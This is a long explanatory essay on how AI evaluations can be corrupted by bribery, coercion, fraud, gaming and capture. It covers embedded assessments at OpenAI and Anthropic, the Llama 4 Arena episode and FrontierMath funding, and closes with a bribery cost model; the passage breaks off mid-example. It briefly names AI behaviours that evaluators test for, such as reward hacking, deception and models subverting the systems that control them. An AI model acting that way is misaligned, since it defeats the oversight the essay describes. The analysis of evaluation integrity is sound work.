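# When high-stakes AI evaluations attract bribery, pressure and fraud

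## What do AI evaluators do, and how much money depends on their results?

An AI evaluation is a test, audit or review of an AI system or the company that builds it. Some evaluations measure how well a model writes software or answers medical questions. Others look for dangers, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or a tendency to deceive users. A growing number examine the company, such as how it guards its models against theft or decides that one is ready for release. Until a few years ago, researchers ran such tests mostly to compare methods, and a wrong score did little harm outside the laboratory. By 2026, customers, investors and the US government were acting on the results, so anyone who could change a result could also affect where money went. In sport, accounting and credit rating, people have long paid, threatened or deceived referees and inspectors whose decisions had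 similar financial effects.

The evaluator is the person or organisation that produces the result, and the developer is the company whose system or practices the evaluator examines. The developers that come up most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Who evaluates, and for whom

Evaluators differ most in where their money comes from and who picked them for the job.

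| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test team | The developer | The developer | Managers deciding on release; the public, if the company publishes |
| Leaderboard | Investors, and customers who buy private testing | Developers who submit models; buyers who trust the ranking | Anyone, for the ranking; the customer, for private tests |
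| Paid tester or certifier | The client, which may be the developer or a buyer | The client | The client, and whoever asks to see the certificate |
| Donor-funded nonprofit | Philanthropists | The nonprofit itself, though the developer must agree to any inside access | The public and the developer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | Officials and the developer; sometimes the public |
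| Embedded evaluator | Donors or the developer, depending on the contract | The developer | The developer first, then the public |

A developer's own staff usually know its systems best, and outsiders have the least reason to take their word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, liken the practice to companies "grading their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. (Many of those authors work for organisations that supply the outside audits they recommend, which doesn't make them wrong.)

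A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by test score or by users' votes. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena also sells detailed performance analysis to developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

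Paid testers work for whoever hires them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Curi also noted that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of marketing. That may explain a complaint from Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, that many tests measure only performance and not how often a model creates security holes in software. A certifier does similar work but gives a pass or fail that the client can show to others.

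Donor-funded nonprofits do not depend on developers' fees. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, says it takes no funding from the leading developers. But a nonprofit still needs the developer's consent to see anything beyond the public product. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who had authority only over the design never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding relies on published documents, but a lack of control over resources would limit evaluators in California in the same way.

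The same pattern appears among government institutes. Adan and colleagues reviewed three joint testing exercises by a ten-member international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but no document shows that it ran a model.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer and has access to its non-public systems. The arrangement is new. OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November 2026, under terms it negotiated with each.

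### One evaluation from start to finish

One of those four, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before starting work. With those terms, we can follow a single evaluation and note who could change the outcome at each step.

OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who come on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a less scrupulous developer could use the same power to keep out the one specialist likely to find a problem.

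The test content comes next. Transluce will examine the internal tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended). It will see selected tests and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. On a leaderboard or a certification exam, the danger at this step is instead that someone who knows the questions in advance can leak them.

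The developer then supplies the system. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents. Nearly all of this comes through OpenAI first, and it is hard for an outside evaluator to check whether a set of transcripts is complete or a model is the same one that customers use. Brundage and colleagues define four "assurance levels" for audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so an evaluator working in 2026 has to take some of what it receives on trust.

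Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score at launch through Arena's early-release route to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell. If the two turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it can test again.

Running a test also offers less visible ways to influence the result. OpenAI provides the devices and pays for the computing, while Transluce may use some of its own tools. Whoever runs a test decides how many attempts a model gets, how carefully to write the prompts and when to stop. These choices matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer may want a low score, because a low score from a careless run is hard to tell apart from one earned by a harmless model. Arena makes a similar choice about how often each model comes up for a vote. It may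 show new models more often, for instance, and it reweights the votes afterwards so that this does not bias the scores.

The next step is scoring. If a program marks the answers, there is little to influence apart from the program. Human judges can favor one result without leaving a trace. These judges include Arena's voters and the Transluce researchers who will decide whether a test for deception is any good.

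Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and has a contractual right to request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information (a redaction right). Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not settled. Results on internal-only models stay out of the public report. METR works under comparable conditions when it checks Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material the reviewers used, including a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public never saw, and the reviewers try to mark which conclusions rest on such material.

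The last step is to publish the results in time. A true report that arrives after the launch, or after the sale of shares, may be no more useful to the public than a false one. Arena's rules on publication depend on whether the model is already public. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can pause it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The developer of an unreleased model can have it tested under an anonymous label, receive the results privately and withdraw it at any time.

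### Bribes, threats and subtler influences

A bribe is anything of value given to an evaluator to change a result, including money, a future job or a contract. If a developer lets an embedded evaluator know that they can have a well-paid job for softening the section on deception, that is a bribe even if nobody mentions a price. Coercion changes a result by threatening the evaluator with a loss, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the end of access. For example, a developer coerces a nonprofit by telling it to soften its draft or lose access to the next model.

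Fraud on the evaluator means giving it false material, which can lead even an honest evaluator to produce a false result. In the plainest case, a company submits a specially tuned model for testing and sells a different one. Arena's written confirmation exists for this case. Unlike bribery, which requires at least two people who both know about it, this fraud needs no accomplice outside the developer.

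Gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It is harder to classify because it may break no rule. Arena lets developers test several variants of a model before release, so they may be tempted to launch one that scored well by luck. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone moves a model's rating by roughly 11 points in either direction (one standard deviation on Arena's chess-style scale). A developer that tests ten equally good variants and launches the one with the highest score can expect that score to be about 17 points above the model's true level. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release to average out the luck, but by then the developer will already have used the higher score in its launch announcement.

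Capture happens when an evaluator gradually drifts towards the interests of those it evaluates, without any single corrupt deal. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe how it can start when people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even though nobody censors them. An evaluator that stops proposing the tests a developer dislikes, because the last three proposals went nowhere, is already partly captured. Social ties may add to the problem. Curi quotes a view common among companies and safety officials, that the field has always been small and close-knit and that former developer employees make good evaluators. Both claims are probably true, but some White House officials hold the closeness against the existing groups.

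A job offer to a talented evaluator affects that person's incentives in the same way whether it is made in good faith or bad faith, and an outsider may never learn which it was.

### Where the money comes in

Evaluation has become a business, and Arena is the clearest example. It incorporated in April 2025 and raised $100 million a month later, according to the research firm Sacra. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley. By October investors had put in $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million around the turn of the year to $100 million in June. Constantin adds that this income depends on how much testing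 customers order and does not recur automatically. This matters for Arena's independence because a developer annoyed by its ranking could order less the next month without breaking a contract.

Developers stand to gain or lose far more money from the results than evaluators earn. Rankings affect sales, because companies often start from one when choosing between models, and a high place is good advertising. Private investors also read the rankings when they decide what a developer is worth.

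A stock market listing puts even more money at stake, because a company sells a large block of shares at one price on one day. US securities law requires the company to disclose material risks to buyers, which could include a grave safety finding. Investors who bought shares without knowing about such a finding can sue. A developer about to list therefore has a strong interest in both what an evaluator concludes and when the conclusion appears.

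Government permission became a factor on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies must build a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and fix the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists its three parts: developers may ask the government whether a model is likely to cross the threshold, give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to pick those partners. Under one clause, the order cannot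 be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, the rules on which technology may reach foreigners. The models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been available to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

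Commentators with quite different politics drew the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval regime under a voluntary name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes much the same case, and reports that the administration apparently completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. This seems right as a description of June, but it is less clear how far test results drove the decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a run of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If officials act on instinct or on a grudge, a developer gains little by corrupting a test. A fixed threshold would make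 decisions fairer, but it would also give developers a reason to corrupt the test, and many would want their models to score low.

Procurement, insurance and certificates matter less so far. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that the federal review might influence what large companies buy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they purchase AI, with especially strong rules in health and defence. They also want governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, to require the leading developers to carry explicit cover when they sell to the state, and to set up an accreditation scheme for auditors. If governments adopt these recommendations, a developer that fails an audit could lose a contract or its insurance, which rarely happens now.

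### The value of one changed result

None of the sums above is the amount that somebody would gain by corrupting an evaluation. A developer may earn billions a year and stand to gain almost nothing from a better score, because its customers would have bought anyway. What counts is the difference that one result makes:

value of a changed result = (chance of the favourable decision with the changed result − chance with the true one) × gain from that decision

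If several readers act on the same result, their amounts add up.

A clean evaluation result can be worth far less than the headline figures. Suppose a developer's new model would earn $10 million a day more than its old one. Losing the new model for 19 days, as long as Anthropic's two models were off the market, would cost the developer $190 million. If a bad cybersecurity result raises the chance of such a withdrawal from 10% to 50%, replacing it with a clean one is worth 0.4 × $190 million, or $76 million. If officials decide mostly on other grounds and the bad result raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, a clean result is worth $9.5 million, even though the developer's annual revenue is the same.

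A share sale works differently. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans to sell $10 billion of new shares, and an unpublished finding would lower the price by 1%. Hiding the finding would bring the company an extra $100 million in cash and spare existing shareholders a loss of about $5 billion on paper. Delaying the unaltered report until the day after the sale would also bring in the full $100 million, but it would only postpone the shareholders' loss.

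These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much a developer's sales increase when it moves from second place to first on Arena, or how much one safety report changes a company's valuation. The closest work is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which analyzes public evidence on how companies respond to outside evaluations, not the financial effects.

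The formula indicates that changing a result is worth most near a threshold or where a decision rests on a single result. When two models are five points apart at the top of a ranking, the 17 points gained by picking the luckiest of ten variants can decide their order. For a model 100 points behind, the same gain changes nothing that a buyer would notice. When several evaluators test the same model independently, a false report from one of them shifts the decision less and is easier to spot. A false report has more influence and is harder to spot when the buyer insists on a pass-or-fail certificate issued by one firm.

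People other than the developer might also pay for a particular result. A rival gains when the developer's model fails. An investor who has bet that the developer's share price will fall gains from an alarming report, whether or not it is true, and people who bet on AI rankings can profit from a change in either direction. Inside the developer, an employee whose bonus depends on a launch date could gain a few hundred thousand dollars from a result that is worth little to the company, and that employee may also prepare the files for the evaluator.

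## Have AI evaluators already been bribed, pressured or deceived?

There appears to be no public case in which a court, regulator or company has proved that someone bribed an AI evaluator. There are, however, public reports of a serious but unproven accusation of fraudulent certification, a developer that entered one model in a ranking and released another, and a benchmark whose main funder was kept secret. There is also a good deal of pressure and dependence on record, much of which evaluators have disclosed themselves.

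The lack of a proven bribe is only weak evidence that nobody has paid one. Both parties to a bribe want to hide it, outsiders rarely see an evaluator's drafts, and no body investigates AI evaluations the way some investigate match-fixing in sport. But large sums have depended on these results for only a year or two, so there may be little to find yet.

### An accusation of certificates without real audits

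The most serious accusation concerns Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security and privacy certificates. Young technology firms, including AI companies, often need these certificates before a large customer will sign a contract. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack author writing as DeepDelver alleged that Delve had given customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that the audit firms merely signed conclusions drafted before any auditor had looked at the company.

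Delve called the post misleading. It said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It also said that the supposedly invented evidence was a set of templates for customers to adapt. In April, Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. The split looks bad for Delve, but an investor can leave for many reasons, and the accusation still came from an anonymous author.

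If the allegations are true, auditors who believed the evidence were victims of fraud, but any who knew it was invented were signing off for money, and their fees would be hard to tell apart from bribes. Delve's defence relies on the auditors being separate from Delve, which protects a buyer only if the auditors actually carry out checks. Buyers usually can't tell whether they did, because the certificate looks the same either way.

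### Llama 4 and the private tests on Arena

The best-documented case of a misleading result involves Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) for one model, Maverick. But Arena's visitors had voted on an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Users noticed within days, partly because Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version in small print. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena later ranked the released version 32nd.

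A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Meta denied this, and nobody has proved it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to know, but he had not led the Llama work and disagreed with the company's new direction, so his remarks fall short of a confession.

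It is harder to say whether Meta deceived the evaluator, because the name of the model that Arena tested included the word "experimental", which gave Arena some warning. The people misled most were those who saw second place in an advertisement and assumed they could download the model that had earned it. The case also gives some idea of the detection probability, the chance that a corrupt act is found out and punished. Outsiders caught the switch quickly because Meta had released the downloadable model and anyone could compare it with the one Arena tested. They could not have made that comparison with a model that stayed inside the company.

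Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million Arena votes, that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the top scorer would be rated about 22 points too high by chance after 1,000 votes, compared with 17 points for the top scorer of ten. That is far too little to explain Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd place, so most of its advantage must have come from the tuning.

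The study also found that a few large developers received most of the useful data. Google and OpenAI each got roughly a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got about 30%. The researchers then trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

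Arena replied that it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier and that any developer could use it. It also objected that ArenaHard relies on an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so a gain there does not show how far the model would have climbed in the human vote. That is a fair objection, and it weakens the study's most quoted number. The reply on private testing is less convincing, because a policy open to everyone still gives the biggest advantage to developers that can afford to build 27 variants. Many of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, but their motives do not change the number of private variants.

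None of this involved a payment to Arena for a better place. It was gaming, largely within the rules of the time. (Studies of vote-rigging, and of staff who bet on AI results, belong with the later discussion of betting.)

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%, and Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

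Epoch apologised for not being more open and said its contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI earlier. It later clarified that OpenAI did not have the solutions to a reserved set of 50 problems, which could be used to check for memorised answers. When the public version of o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested innocent reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used more computing power on each problem, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one announced in December.

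The only established problem in the FrontierMath case is therefore an undisclosed financial tie. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers or asked Epoch to change a score. But the contract kept the tie secret until the impressive result was ready, so readers in December 2024 could not discount the score as they could have if OpenAI had funded the test openly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

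Evaluators' own disclosures are the best evidence about pressure, and METR has published the most detailed ones. On November 5, 2026, it released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the largest listing ever.

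The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

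Someone who wanted to please Anthropic would not have known for certain which answer it wanted. A company whose product improves twice as fast is attractive to investors, but the same finding could bring regulation, because AI that speeds up its own development may advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to control it.

Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

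The loss matters because the public evidence is ambiguous. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic who sees only these numbers could settle on 1.4, whereas METR preferred a figure near 2, partly because of information it could not disclose. Here the redactions made an alarming conclusion less persuasive, whatever Anthropic's motive.

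Anthropic's stated motive was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating, a public account of how Anthropic achieved the acceleration could make the danger worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The company presents deep access for a few evaluators as the alternative to publishing everything. Other developers have similar arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

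The public cannot tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one, however, so somebody outside the company needs to see the full text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then compare the redacted and full versions without revealing the contents to rivals.

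Chan and Huamani report that developers do not pay METR but give it access and free tokens (the units in which they sell the use of their models), which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used most of the tokens for data analysis. Free tokens that support METR's general engineering save it money it would otherwise have to raise.

Access to companies is probably worth more to METR than the tokens, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. This falls short of coercion, since nobody seems to have made a threat, but METR and every developer that deals with it know that it could lose access.

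Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not reacting to a bad finding, but it knows how it spends its computing power and could have guessed the result without seeing METR's draft. The public record doesn't show whether the reason was embarrassment, secrecy or lack of time.

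One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and received an offer but declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the offer to influence the report. METR handled the matter about as well as an organisation of its size could, but such a review works only if staff disclose their job talks. A reviewer is also more likely to notice a biased sentence than a question the conflicted person never asked.

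METR's reports are evidence against the idea that Anthropic has bribed or frightened it into silence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the company's risk report understated the acceleration. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would hardly have published these findings just before a listing. METR may still have left out something worse, but the findings are better evidence of its independence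 than a general promise would be.

Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, depends on it more directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can probably meet the financial requirement, since one client's fee is small beside its total revenue. But the two companies have been partners in selling Claude to businesses since December 2025, so Accenture has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

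### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot followed on November 16, when OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Transluce and METR, it chose Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire, which sells tools for examining what happens inside a model.

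| Evaluator | What it examines | What could limit or colour its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert the people and systems that control them, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error | Sets its own priorities, but only within one run and the access agreed |
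| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Like Transluce, Apollo may explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo therefore has grounds to refuse a request meant only to hide an unfavorable finding, but such findings will usually rest on confidential information, which OpenAI may ask it to remove.

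The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs that OpenAI would have to let it see. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule gives the power to confirm the remark to the company it embarrasses. OpenAI does have a decent reason for the rule, because a remark over lunch may be wrong and an evaluator should check it before publishing it.

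Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, even if the employee contacted Apollo first. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees at all. Von Arx also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Evaluators who can't interview employees or read internal messages mostly learn about issues they already knew to ask about.

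OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This may well be true, but it is less access than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

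Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. An inconclusive result is much more convenient for a developer than a finding of a problem, and a developer can get one by restricting access, without influencing anyone's judgment.

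The board committee that hears unsettled disputes is independent of management but is part of the OpenAI group, so no outsider makes the final decision. OpenAI also provides for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which are minimum gaps between working for a developer and evaluating it, in either order. Transluce will describe its working conditions under a shared standard, AEF-1.

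The prospect of future work is a subtler influence. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details, so Transluce will publish its first findings around the time it is negotiating for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but a larger project matters a great deal to a small research organisation.

Goodfire has the most complicated position. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has owned part of Goodfire since investing in it in 2025, and Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. These ties could give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI's models too harshly or too leniently. Mowshowitz thinks the present arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If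 so, the conflict matters less, because people expect a contractor to serve its client. It would matter more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that its models are safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, between Altman's promise and the start of the pilot, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke the company's trust (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had worked on safety and were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The researchers reject the accusation.

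Any company may fire people who leak its secrets, and an AI developer has better reasons than most to protect its own. The public evidence does not show who is right, or whether the information concerned a danger that outsiders should have been told about. The case therefore does not prove that OpenAI coerced an evaluator.

They may still have affected evaluations. Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. After October 1, an OpenAI employee who noticed something worrying had a recent example of what can happen to someone accused of sharing too much. The approval rule in Apollo's contract makes the safe course clearer, since an employee can ask for permission first, but the company then learns who wanted to talk. Some employees will keep quiet even if OpenAI never intended to discourage them.

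### Friends, former colleagues and donors

The remaining complaints are about evaluators' ties to developers. Curi reported that some White House officials hold these ties against the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

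In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the financial ties and friendships around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traces how staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also traces how investors in AI companies fund some of those charities. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid for the inspectors of oil companies through a charity.

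These ties are real, and METR does not deny its own. It refuses payment from the developers it assesses and discloses conflicts. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, although METR applies it to itself. It also works better when one person has a conflict, such as a job offer, than when nearly everyone in a network has the same friends and donors, because a colleague without the conflict may then be hard to find.

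The critics have not shown that any tie changed a result, and it isn't clear which way a tie would bias one. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on the company, while one whose donors fear extinction has a reason to find danger. These pressures do not reliably cancel out, and a reader of a single report cannot tell which was stronger. METR's criticisms of Anthropic could have come from an honest evaluator or from one inclined to alarm. Someone with different friends and funding would have to examine the same evidence to tell which, and most of the best evidence for the Anthropic assessment is still confidential.

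## When does bribing an evaluator pay?

No bribe of an AI evaluator has been proven, so the best guide to when one would make sense is the economics of crime. Most of that work starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. It assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Offences become rarer when conviction is more likely, punishment is harsher or honest work pays better. This holds even if people do not calculate precisely, as long as they respond to the odds.

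### From the athlete to the evaluator

Holden and Rodenberg, in *The Sports Bribery Act*, applied Becker's reasoning to an athlete who receives an offer of money to fix a match. If we ignore attitudes to risk, the athlete accepts when

(1 − p)qG − p(F + R) + C > 0

Here p is the chance that someone detects the fix, q is the chance that the fix works, and G is what the athlete earns if it works undetected. F is the financial penalty, and R is the money value of the other legal and reputational penalties. C is the money value of how the athlete feels about cheating, which is negative for anyone with a conscience. Suppose a fix would earn the athlete $100,000, works 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of detection, with penalties worth $500,000. The expected gain is $72,000 and the expected penalty is $50,000, so the athlete accepts unless C is below −$22,000.

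An evaluator's position is slightly different. In the athlete's model the money arrives only if the fix succeeds, but an evaluator who softens a paragraph has delivered what the briber asked for, even if the reader of the report ignores it. So assume that the briber pays whether or not the result changes. Assume also that detection cancels both sides' gains: the evaluator forfeits the bribe, and the briber gets no benefit from the false result. The evaluator loses a fine F and future earnings L if someone detects the deal, and bears a moral cost m either way. For a risk-neutral evaluator, one who cares only about the average outcome, the lowest acceptable bribe is

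B* = [p(F + L) + m] / (1 − p)

The briber gains V if the result changes, and the bribe raises the chance of that by q. Detection costs the briber D in fines, lost business and reputation. Both sides can come out ahead when

V > (B* + pD) / [(1 − p)q]

V is the value of a changed result, such as the $76 million in the earlier example of a developer that might have to withdraw its new model for 19 days.

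### A company and a trader

In this invented example, a bribe has a 10% chance of being detected. An evaluator who is caught pays a $500,000 fine and loses $2 million in future earnings. The moral cost of taking the bribe is $500,000. The lowest bribe the evaluator would accept is therefore about $830,000. The bribe raises the chance of a changed result by 30 percentage points, because other evidence also affects the result and colleagues may correct it.

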